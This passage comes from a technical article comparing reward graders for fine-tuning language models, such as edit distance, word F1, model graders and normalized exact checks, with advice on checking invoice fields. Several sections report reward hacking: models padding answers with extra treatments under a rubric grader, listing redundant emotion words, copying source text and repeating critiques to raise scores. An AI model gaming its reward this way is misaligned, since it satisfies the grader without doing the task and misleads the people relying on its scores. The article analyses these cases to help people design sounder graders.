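The experiment therefore compares similarity with an exact check that rejects nearly every correct answer. This is good evidence that similarity works better than such a check, but a working check for patches would run the project's tests, which Wei and colleagues leave to future work. They also acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring correct repairs that look different from the reference patch. An invoice total is easier to check because there is usually one correct string after normalization, and a model that can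 read invoices will often produce it.

### Text similarity against a model's judgment

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two similarity rewards for code repair at NVIDIA. The lexical reward, following Wei and colleagues, measured how closely the text of a patch matched the developer's. The semantic reward was the probability that a second model, Kimi-Dev-72B, gave to "yes" when asked whether the two patches were similar in meaning. Both rewards were −1 for a patch that the software could not parse and 0 for one that left the code unchanged.

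Wang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with each reward, then repeated both runs with every similarity below 0.5 set to 0. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified with four answers per problem, first with the right files supplied and then with four files selected by a search. The table gives the average percentage of bugs fixed per answer and the percentage fixed by at least one of the four answers.

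| Training reward | Right files, average | Right files, any of four | Searched files, average | Searched files, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Lexical | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Semantic | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Semantic, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Removing lexical scores below 0.5 improved all four results, so Wang and colleagues conclude that these scores tend to guide training unreliably. Semantic scores seemed to remain useful below 0.5, since the same cut-off lowered three of the four results for the semantic reward. The researchers chose the semantic reward without a cut-off for their final models.

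These differences are small. With the right files, the cut-off's gain of 0.2 percentage points on 500 problems means one more bug fixed per pass through the set. Each average covers several answers from one trained model, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The semantic reward's lead of 1.1 points with searched files is stronger evidence, but it could also be partly luck.

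Even if the finding about low scores is right, it helps little with near misses, which usually pass the same ANLS cut-off. Wang and colleagues didn't include an exact-match reward, so their experiment can't show whether lexical similarity was better than exact matching.

They also tried penalizing bad form when training on programming problems. They gave −1 to answers whose reasoning switched between languages, and the model's coding got worse. They suspect that in groups with no correct answer, the penalty encouraged wrong answers that stayed in one language, just as the rambling reply favored near misses in the account-number example.

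A smaller experiment separates the parts of a mixed reward. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write programs from instructions with typos, substituted words or paraphrases. They had no reference answers, so they grouped the model's own programs by structure and used one from the largest group as the target. One part of the reward was each program's similarity to the target, calculated as the average of Levenshtein similarity and the overlap between their sets of tokens. The other parts were for producing a code block and for not repeating the prompt.

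| Training reward | Typos | Substituted words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Similarity alone | 50.6 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Format and no repetition | 53.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| All three | 55.5 | 59.1 | 62.2 |

The figures are the percentages of HumanEval problems solved, which the benchmark checks by running tests on the programs. Similarity alone made the model worse on prompts with typos, but adding it to the other two rewards improved every result. Yang and colleagues tested on only 164 problems, so a difference of 0.6 percentage points is a single problem. The target could also be wrong, so this is a weaker test of similarity rewards than one with verified references.

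Textual similarity did much worse on long written answers. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the same GRPO set-up with four different rewards to train Qwen2.5 models on questions whose reference answers averaged 185 words. ROUGE-L, a text similarity option on hosted services, is based on the longest common subsequence of words, so in its usual form it is the Indel ratio computed on words instead of characters. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings in context. The other two rewards were models trained on human ratings or preferences: PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues built, and the larger GRM.

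GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, clarity, conciseness and completeness.

| Training reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward made both sizes of model worse than their untrained versions. For the smaller model, the share of answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 9%. This is further evidence against OpenAI's advice to use text similarity graders for open-ended responses.

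The references may partly explain the low ratings. Some came from Reddit, and supervised fine-tuning on the references produced even lower ratings, 2.57 and 2.59. GPT-4 apparently preferred the models' original style to the references' style, so a reward for copying the references would lower its ratings even if the metric measured resemblance perfectly. GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers, which Li and colleagues think inflated GRM's ratings. In their human evaluation, people preferred answers from the PrefBERT models to those from models trained on the traditional metrics. These results don't establish how to grade a single value, where style hardly matters.

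### Edit distance and unit tests for document parsing

Reading a scanned page is closer to reading an invoice, and developers have used both kinds of reward successfully for this task. *Infinity Parser* (2025) describes a model that converts scanned pages to formatted text. To reward both the content of a page and its structure, its developers trained it with GRPO on a weighted mixture of three scores, one based on Levenshtein distance from the reference and two that check the page's paragraphs and their order. The model writes the page without a chain of thought.

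Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) of the Allen Institute for AI took the opposite approach in *olmOCR 2*, scoring each page with pass/fail tests, called unit tests after the small checks programmers write for software. A test might check that a phrase appears exactly, that a table cell with a certain value is next to the right cell, or that a formula looks the same as the original when displayed. The main reward was the fraction of tests the page passed.

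They give two reasons for preferring tests to edit distance. Edit distance can heavily penalize differences that don't matter, such as whether a floating caption comes before or after the passage beside it. It can also give partial credit to a serious error, such as a caption in the middle of a passage. In one of their examples, the formula that displays correctly has code that looks less like the reference than the code of the formula that doesn't.

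On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit in a table lowers Levenshtein similarity by 0.0005. Moving a 100-character caption to an equally good position can take up to 200 edits and lower it by 0.1, 200 times as much. Poznanski and colleagues created an average of 14 tests per page, so if one of them covers the cell with the wrong digit, the error lowers the score by about 0.07, and the caption's position doesn't affect the score.

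This reward still gives partial credit. A page that passes 12 of 14 tests scores higher than one that passes 10, so the model can learn from pages it never gets entirely right. But only fully correct items get credit, so a cell with one wrong digit gets none. A customer who extracts ten fields from an invoice could use the same design by checking each field for an exact match after normalization and using the fraction of correct fields as the score.

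Checking the original benchmark's tests by hand had taken hours, so Poznanski and colleagues automated test creation for training. Claude Sonnet 4 recreated real pages as HTML, at a cost of about $0.12 each, and a program generated 30,381 tests from the HTML for 2,186 pages. The model being trained saw an image of the recreated page, so any mistake Claude made in reading the original did no harm. During training, the model generated 28 answers per page and received small additional rewards for ending the output properly and including information about the document.

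On olmOCR-Bench, a benchmark built from the same kinds of tests, the final stage of development raised the overall score from 78.5 to 82.4 and the table score from 72.9 to 84.9. The unit-test reward accounts for only part of these gains, because this stage also added new supervised training data and averaged the weights of six separately trained models. The new supervised data alone raised the table score to 77.9, with the overall score nearly unchanged at 78.3.

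The edit-distance model, Infinity-Parser, did as well as olmOCR 2 on this benchmark. Poznanski and colleagues list scores of 79.1 for its June 2025 release and 82.5 for its October release, both reported by its developers. The October release scored 85.0 on tables, against 84.9 for olmOCR 2. It was better at long passages of tiny text (86.4 against 81.9) and worse at leaving out headers and footers (88.7 against 96.1). The benchmark should, if anything, favor olmOCR 2, which trained on tests of the same kind.

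Edit distance evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to read table values accurately. The October version of *Infinity Parser* still uses normalized Levenshtein distance as one of its three rewards. As with speech, partial credit suits transcription better than it suits most tasks. But the two systems differ in training data and development as well as rewards, so comparing their equal scores can't isolate the effect of edit distance. Poznanski and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the two rewards to future work.

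Other developers have since adopted unit tests. *LightOnOCR* (2026) extends the olmOCR tests with additional rewards. *TexOCR* (2026), which converts pages to LaTeX code, turns nine quality measures into pass/fail tests, including a check on the numbers in tables and a comparison of formulas after normalization. These systems make the method look practical, but neither provides the missing comparison with edit distance.

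### Partial credit on short factual answers

The closest controlled experiment to a single-value field comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026). Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The answers are mostly short facts, such as names and dates. The exact-match reward was a normalized exact check, because the grader normalized both the answer and the references before comparing them.

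The alternative was word F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. A third reward added a floor of 0.1 for a well-formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. Jayadas and colleagues ran each reward with three random seeds and five sampled answers per question, keeping everything else the same. They tested the models on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which the models had not trained on.

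The table gives the fraction of exactly correct answers, averaged over the benchmarks. The untrained model scored 0.092. The first four result columns use the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, which all nine runs completed. The last column uses the full runs, which varied in length between seeds.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean at 180 steps | Mean of full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
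| Word F1 with a format floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |
| Word F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

Training on exact match produced the fewest exact matches with every seed. This is stronger evidence for partial credit than the patch result, because the exact check accepted correct answers and the final test used the same standard. Sparse rewards probably explain the result. Only 4.5% to 4.8% of answers were exactly right early in training, so at least 78% of the groups of five would have contained no correct answer and produced no update under the exact check. Jayadas and colleagues favor this explanation, but they didn't record how much the scores varied within each group.

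The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27, and one reward or another would do so one time in nine. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints using the same questions they report results on, which can inflate some scores more than others. They consider only the gap for seed 44 clearly larger than this effect, and that gap shrank with more training. By step 310, the exact-match model had risen from 0.249 to 0.318, slightly above the model with the format floor at 0.309. The model trained with word F1 alone had reached 0.352.

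The exact-match models' main weakness was failing to finish. On questions that required several facts, they stopped without an answer 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for word F1 and 5.0% for word F1 with the floor. Under every reward, completed answers were most often correct after two searches. Of those answers, 38.6% were correct for exact match, 37.8% for word F1 and 34.1% for word F1 with the floor. The completed answers may come from different mixes of easy and hard questions, so this doesn't prove that exact match taught greater accuracy. But the results suggest trying an exact check with a small bonus for finishing, which Jayadas and colleagues didn't test. They note that sampling more than five answers per question might fix the problem without changing the reward.

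The training logs show why a customer shouldn't choose between graders by comparing average rewards. With seed 44, word F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358. The floor raised that reward by giving credit to well-formatted wrong answers, and the run had the lowest peak rate of exactly correct training answers, 20.5%. The exact-match run peaked at a reward of only 0.216 but a correct rate of 21.6%.

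Earlier comparisons of exact match and word F1 had conflicting results. Jayadas and colleagues cite R1-Searcher, a search model with seven billion parameters, for which word F1 did better in a single run. They also cite a study of models with three billion parameters or more in which word F1 did worse because the models learned to stop giving final answers. Word F1 overtook exact match only after the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports that exact match gave a seven-billion-parameter model no training signal with groups of four answers, so the developers switched to word F1. This is another case of an exact check being too sparse, but it doesn't compare two successful runs.

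Word F1 also gives much less credit for near misses than edit distance does. It counts a word with one wrong character as a different word, as these pairs show.

| Reference answer | Wrong answer | Word F1 | Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1949 | 0 | 0.750 |
| $4,350.00 | $4,850.00 | 0 | 0.889 |
| 5 mg | 5 mcg | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| John Doe | Joan Doe | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| 12 March 2024 | 13 March 2024 | 0.667 | 0.923 |

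For a one-word value such as a year or an amount, word F1 and a normalized exact check give the same score. The advantage that Jayadas and colleagues found must therefore come from answers with several words, where a model can get part of a name or phrase right. That result supports partial credit for whole correct words when exact answers are rare, but it can't justify giving a wrong amount a score of 0.889. None of these experiments trains one model on edit distance and another on a normalized exact check for fields with a single correct value, the comparison a customer processing invoices would need.

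## What happened in reported fine-tuning runs

Developers have also published accounts of individual training runs, some with rewards much closer to those a customer would write. A single run can show that a model learned a behavior under a particular reward, but without a second model trained on a different reward, it can't show that the reward caused the behavior or how often other runs would repeat it.

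OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (May 2025) is the account closest to a customer's situation. This worked example trains o4-mini to answer questions about patients, such as which disease or treatment fits a case. The reference answers are mostly short phrases like "gall stone ileus". OpenAI drew 100 training and 100 test questions from a public dataset, told the model to reply with exactly one phrase, and tried three graders in turn.

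### A string grader with no progress

The first grader weighted token_set_ratio, the RapidFuzz function that compares the words two strings share, at 0.85 and an exact match on the raw text at 0.15. OpenAI wanted partial credit because clinicians can phrase the same outcome in several ways. An answer identical to the reference scores 1, and any other answer scores at most 0.85. The table shows some of o4-mini's answers before training.

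| Reference answer | Model's answer | token_set_ratio | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | 1.000 | 0.85 |
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| pituitary adenoma | hypopituitarism | 0.563 | 0.48 |
| postinfectious glomerulonephritis | acute rheumatic fever | 0.259 | 0.22 |
| hippocampus | amygdala | 0.211 | 0.18 |

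"Gallstone ileus" differs from its reference by one space, so the ratio is 30/31 and the score is 85% of that, or 0.82. "Hypopituitarism" shares no whole word with "pituitary adenoma", but the strings have nine letters in common in the same order, out of 32 characters between them. The ratio is 18/32, and the score is 0.48. The model gets nearly half credit because the two terms share a root, although a pituitary adenoma is a tumor and hypopituitarism is a hormone deficiency that such a tumor can cause.

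The grader can also rank a vague answer above a correct one. If the reference is "gall stone ileus", the answer "ileus" would score 0.85 because the reference contains that word, even though the answer doesn't mention the gallstone. The correct answer "gallstone ileus" scores slightly less.

OpenAI calls the average score "accuracy" and takes its starting value of about 0.6 as a strong signal that training can help. But in the first of three passes through the training questions, only 16 of the 100 answers matched the reference exactly and scored 1. They contributed 0.16 to the average of 0.57, and the other 0.41 was partial credit for the remaining 84. Some of those 84 were correct but worded differently, so the true accuracy was above 16%, but the average doesn't show by how much.

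When OpenAI trained a model with this grader, the reward stagnated. OpenAI attributed this to a signal that wasn't rich enough for the model to learn from. The scores had many gradations, so they more likely failed because they followed spelling too closely to guide medical reasoning than because every answer got 0, as happens with exact checks on hard tasks. The training set was also small, and without a run on an exact check, it is impossible to say whether a different string grader would have done better.

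### Padding under a model grader

For the second grader, OpenAI asked GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with the reference and add up points from a rubric:

- 0.15 for an exact match of the words
- 0.35 for a clinical synonym
- 0.35 for the same disease family
- 0.15 for a partial overlap of terms
- a deduction of 0.10 for a completely unrelated answer

The model soon learned to exploit this rubric by padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which raised scores, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model recommended a 325 mg chewable aspirin plus nitroglycerin. It expanded "continue unfractionated heparin" by adding warfarin, a second anticoagulant, with instructions for overlapping the two. OpenAI found no matching improvement in clinical accuracy.

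This is good evidence of padding, since the prompt asked for one phrase and OpenAI quotes the answers that broke that rule. But the padding appeared when a language model graded the answers, not when the string grader did. Although the string grader's token_set_ratio also tolerates padding, OpenAI doesn't describe the answers from the first run, which used that grader, so there is no evidence that the model learned to exploit it.

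OpenAI attributes the padding to the credit for similar wording, but that can only be part of the explanation. A padded answer isn't an exact match, so if GPT-4.1 followed the rubric strictly, the overlap in wording was worth only 0.15. A larger rise would also need points for a synonym or the same disease family, which a longer answer has more chances to earn, and the rubric didn't deduct points for length.

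Before training, OpenAI used another model, o3, to check whether the grader ranked better answers higher. OpenAI describes this check as a stand-in for review by medical experts. The check used answers from the model before fine-tuning, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that appears only when answers become much longer.

### A smaller weight for wording

The third grader also used GPT-4.1, but with stricter instructions and examples of good and bad answers. It sorted each answer into one of six levels of clinical similarity, from the same concept (1.00) to unrelated (0). The clinical level had a weight of 0.90 and Levenshtein similarity had a weight of 0.10. An unrelated answer scored 0 even if its spelling was similar, and an answer that omitted an important adjective, such as "acute" or "left", lost 0.05.

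The next table compares four worked examples from the prompt with the Levenshtein formula and with what the first grader would have given.

| Reference answer | Answer | Similarity stated in the prompt | Levenshtein similarity | First grader | Third grader, as stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-thalassemia major | beta-thalassemia minor | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.488 |
| valproate | valproic acid | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.982 |
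| acute pancreatitis | pancreatitis | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.843 |
| riboflavin | riboflavin deficiency | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

The first two rows show why the change was worthwhile. Beta-thalassemia major is a blood disorder that leaves patients dependent on transfusions, while the minor form is largely harmless. The string grader would give 0.77 to an answer that confuses the two, but only 0.46 to valproic acid as a match for valproate, which OpenAI treats as the same drug. The third of the graders gives valproic acid the higher score.

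The table also shows that language models calculate edit distance poorly. All four similarities in the prompt are wrong, and the one for valproic acid is too high by 0.28. With a weight of 0.10, an error of that size changes the final score by less than 0.03. A customer could avoid the error by computing the similarity in a Python grader and combining the two scores.

The pancreatitis example contains a larger error. The answer leaves out "acute", so under the prompt's rule it should lose 0.05 and score 0.793, but the example gives it the full 0.843. GPT-4.1 therefore received contradictory instructions about the kind of small difference that separates a near miss from a correct answer.

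### What the five-point gain means

OpenAI then trained o4-mini with the third grader and scored the result with the same grader. OpenAI ran each model three times on the 100 test questions.

| Model | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Mean score | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 424 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 1,820 |
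| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 | 353 |

The trained model's worst pass beat the original's best, so random variation between passes probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the trained model's three passes all came from one training run, and a second run with the same settings could have produced a model with different scores. The scores of o3, which had no extra training, differed by 0.064 between passes, more than the 0.053 that training added to o4-mini's mean.

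It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects medical improvement. The trained model used more than four times as many reasoning tokens, and longer reasoning may have improved its answers. It may also have learned GPT-4.1's preferences, since GPT-4.1 supplied both the training reward and the final score. OpenAI notes that the score from the original string grader didn't improve much. That grader is too crude to rule out a medical improvement, but no independent measure confirms one. In a fairer test, clinicians would judge answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

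OpenAI also cites a histogram of scores as a sign of stronger medical reasoning, but the histogram isn't evidence either way because its printed counts are inconsistent with the printed means. If the ten bins run from 0 to 1, the trained model's mean can't exceed 0.62, even if every answer scored at the top of its bin.

The trained model still padded some answers. When the reference was "acute rheumatic fever", it wrote a 99-character answer that also named the underlying infection and the type of immune reaction. That answer scored 0.85, but under the prompt's rules it should have scored 0.92 if the additions left the concept unchanged, or 0.79 if they counted as a harmless modifier. The string grader would also have given it 0.85, because the answer contains every word of the reference.

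The same doubt about independent measures applies to many small experiments. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that open GRPO projects often use one function as reward, final metric and answer extractor, so a higher score may partly reflect the function rather than better answers. In the post's clearest example, a reward for format alone raised correct formatting from 44% to 100% of answers, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

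### Copying and padding in other runs

Other developers have seen models learn to satisfy a text comparison instead of doing the task. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, describes a search agent trained with word F1 as its reward. The reward stayed at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. If both figures describe the same answers, the average credit for an answer that wasn't an exact match rose from 0.32 to 0.38, which offset the loss of exact matches and hid it from anyone watching only the reward.

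By contrast, the controlled search experiment by Jayadas and colleagues favored word F1. That experiment is stronger evidence than Verma's run, but the run still gives customers who use partial credit a reason to track exact accuracy separately.

Models pad their answers when a reward counts matches and ignores extras. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports that an emotion-recognition model learned to list many emotion words, because each one was another chance to match the reference and the reward did not penalize redundant synonyms. The model's developers responded by multiplying the reward by a length penalty.

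*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques that covered a larger share of human criticisms. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. Its developers then tried a learned reward model together with an F1-based score, which should also penalize unmatched criticisms. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. The process reward rose again, while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

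Copying can make answers shorter instead. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model that answered questions from supplied passages and was rewarded according to an automatic check of whether the passages supported its answers. Under GRPO, the share of copied text nearly doubled, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward reached 98.9 out of 100, but the exact-match score fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty for copying cut the copied share to 11.8%, below the untrained model's 38.8%, but exact match was even lower, at 20.2.

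In that run, the model copied text from source passages it could read. A model that learns a reference's template has to discover the wording from its scores, so the run is only indirect evidence for that kind of copying. Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers per question and found that answers with more copying earned more reward. A customer could make the same comparison before training their own model, to check whether a similarity grader favors template wording among the model's existing answers.

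*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case to a grader giving credit for a wrong value in a well-formed answer. The paper studied models that convert pictures of charts and tables into code or text. One table with wrong headings and wrong numbers still scored 0.92 on tree edit distance similarity, a metric that counts changes to a table's structure and cell contents. In the paper's training runs, models trained with text-based rewards became worse at converting tables than the supervised model they started from.

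The researchers interpret the reward's early plateau as consistent with reward hacking. A plateau alone is weak evidence, since Verma saw one in a successful mathematics run where the model had learned most of what it could. The lower table scores are stronger evidence, although the researchers were promoting their own reward model. Infinity-Parser read tables well after training partly on edit distance, so the result isn't universal.

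Karkar's *How does reward structure affect LLM finetuning for domain specific tasks* compared several rewards on school mathematics problems. The model trained with an exact-answer reward scored 53.0% on 1,000 problems, while the one trained with a mixture of embedding similarity and BLEU scored 46.7%. Formatting may explain much of that gap, because a language model that judged 100 responses regardless of their tags accepted 74% and 72%, respectively. Karkar calls the runs very crude, so they add little to the controlled comparisons.

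None of these accounts isolates the effect of an edit-distance reward on a hosted service. OpenAI's example is the only one from such a service, and its padding came from training with a model grader. None documents a model learning a reference's template or length from edit-distance scores, or learning to prefer plausible wrong amounts. The calculations show that a similarity grader would reward these habits, and the reported runs show that models often learn habits that raise their reward. No one has tested whether a model trained on invoice totals would learn these particular habits.

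### Testing a grader on constructed answers

Developers of a document-parsing model tried to find such faults before training. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes their reward, which has 34 terms, including Levenshtein similarity to the reference text. The developers tested every term on constructed answers. In one test, an empty answer earned a quarter of the summed score because terms with nothing to compare returned a middling value instead of 0. The tests also led to a rule that a check on order must require content, since an empty page would otherwise pass.

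They also multiply the similarity score by a factor that falls when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference. For a reference of n characters, the factor doesn't lower the score of an answer of up to 1.5n + 250 characters, unless the answer is too short. That allowance suits a full page, but it is too large for a customer to use on short fields. If the reference were "$4,350.00", an answer could run to 263 characters before its length reduced its credit.

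Some faults appeared only during training. Within ten steps of one run, the formatting term had become the largest influence on how answers were ranked, and the table scores got worse. In another run, Rangapur and colleagues rescaled each term by how much it varied within a group of answers. This gave the penalties too much influence, and the model learned to avoid the penalty for excess formatting by using no formatting at all. The first run resembles the invoice example, in which wording affected the scores more than the amount did, although here the competing terms were explicit parts of the reward.

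A customer with a text grader can run a smaller version of these tests in an afternoon. Useful test answers include an empty string, the template without a value, a near miss, the correct value in a plainer format, and the reference followed by a paragraph of related material. The last would probably have exposed the fault in OpenAI's second grader before training began.

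## How normalized exact checks work and when to use them

The normalized exact check correctly graded all five answers in the first invoice example, but only because someone had decided that a thousands separator and trailing zeros don't matter. Each kind of field needs its own rules for which text differences to ignore.

### From an answer to a standard form

The check needs the answer without the text around it. The safest way to get it is to have the model put it in a named field of a JSON object. If the customer has specified a response format, OpenAI parses the object before passing it to a Python grader. Searching a free-text reply for the answer is riskier. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately careless arithmetic grader that took the first number in the reply, and it accepted 83% of generated wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to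 23%, and tightening the numerical comparison cut it to zero. Ray designed the wrong answers to fool such graders, so the percentages don't predict how a real model would behave, but they do suggest working on extraction first.

The next step removes differences in encoding and spacing. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes several versions of the same digits and spaces. A conversion called NFKC replaces most of these variants with the ordinary characters. It doesn't change the typographic minus sign, so the grader has to replace that separately. It also turns "10³" into "103", so a field with exponents needs its own rule. Trimming outer spaces and a final full stop is safe for nearly every field, but changing case can merge different answers, such as "5 MW" and "5 mW".

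Normalization should keep a number's sign and remove its thousands separators. The decimal mark is harder, since "4.350" means four thousand three hundred and fifty on a German invoice and a little over four on an American one. No rule can tell which is meant from the string alone, so the customer has to state a convention in the prompt, or store one with each document, and reject answers that don't follow it. The comparison should use exact decimals, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic introduces small errors (for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3).

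For a quantity, the grader separates the number from the unit and multiplies the number by a fixed factor, so 5000 mcg becomes 5 mg. For a date, it converts every accepted form to year, month and day. A date such as "03/12/2024" is ambiguous, as the decimal mark is, because it can mean 12 March or 3 December.

Matching names requires a list of aliases, because spelling can't show that Atarax is a brand of hydroxyzine and not of hydralazine. The grader looks up each name and replaces it with an identifier, such as the code for the active ingredient. OpenAI's Python graders have no network access, so the customer has to put the list in the code or store the approved aliases with each question. A list of brand names is reliable in only one market, because the same name can refer to different drugs in different countries, as Dilacor does. For people, a customer number is a better identifier than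 a name if the document has one.

The table puts the earlier pairs through these steps. It again assumes that the field containing "4350" is always in dollars.

| Reference answer | Standard form | Near miss and its standard form | Correct answer in another form and its standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,350.00 | 4350 USD | $4,850.00: 4850 USD | 4350: 4350 USD |
| 1,480.00 EUR | 1480 EUR | 1,480.00 USD: 1480 USD | 1480 EUR: 1480 EUR |
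| 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mcg: 0.005 mg | 5000 mcg: 5 mg |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | 500 mg: 500 mg | 0.05 g: 50 mg |
| 2024-03-12 | 2024-03-12 | 2024-03-13: 2024-03-13 | 12 March 2024: 2024-03-12 |
| -12 | -12 | 12: 12 | -12.0: -12 |
| hydroxyzine | hydroxyzine | hydralazine: hydralazine | Atarax: hydroxyzine |
| E10.9 | E109 | E11.9: E119 | E109: E109 |

The normalized exact check scores every near miss 0 and every correct answer 1. The Indel ratio ranks the near miss above the correct answer in every row but the last.

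### Right answers that the rules reject

The rules accept only the forms their author thought of. Most of the evidence on how often they reject right answers as a result comes from mathematics, where one answer can have many equivalent expressions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and compared three popular rule-based checkers with the verdicts of GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted from a strong reasoning model were right. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on one difficult set.

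In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the rejections instead. They had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual review of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections, not the share of right answers that it rejected. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a checker rejects 14% of its right answers, 36% of all rejections are mistakes even if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, so the two studies are compatible.

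Many of the reasons checkers reject correct answers are mundane. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers in ways that can't change their value and ran four checker configurations on the results. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the configurations were settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face. The default setting accepted 79.9%, and a setting for plain expressions accepted 53.8%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

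Real models don't produce these variants at the rates in Xin's test, so the percentages measure gaps in the rules rather than losses in training. Wrong rejections should be rarer for extraction fields than for mathematics, because an invoice total has far fewer valid forms than a mathematical expression and the cleaning step above removes the most common cause. None of these studies measured wrong rejections for extraction fields, however.

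During training, rejecting correct answers mostly wastes samples. Early in one run by Xu and colleagues, which sampled eight answers per prompt, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the prompts. When language models rechecked the answers, that fell to 35%, so for about 15% of prompts the model had answered correctly at least once but learned nothing from it. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that their rules rejected. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but lengthened training by 25.7%.

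### Why near-miss credit differs from random error

A grader that makes mistakes can still train a model well if the mistakes are random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a grader with two rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. If nothing else about the answer matters, a wrong answer averages ρ₀ and a right one averages 1 − ρ₁, so right answers lead by

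J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

Suppose a pass/fail grader wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.86 and wrong ones 0.20, so the difference, J, is 0.66. Every wrong answer has the same average reward, so the model can't gain by switching from one wrong answer to another.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors by training an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. With probability p, they reversed all the test results for a prompt's group of answers. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, ignoring the algorithm's limits on large changes. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from clean training, although the confidence intervals include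 larger losses. They drew new errors each time the model saw a prompt, which they note does not represent a grader that consistently repeats the same errors.

An edit-distance grader makes systematic errors. When the reference is "$4,350.00", it always scores the wrong answer "$4,850.00" above the correct "4350", so averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error. The credit also depends on what the model writes, so the model can learn to earn credit for wrong answers.

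Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a pass/fail grader with one fault added at a time. Some graders made random mistakes, some accepted any wrong answer within a certain relative distance of the right one, and some rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt.

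| Fault in the training grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
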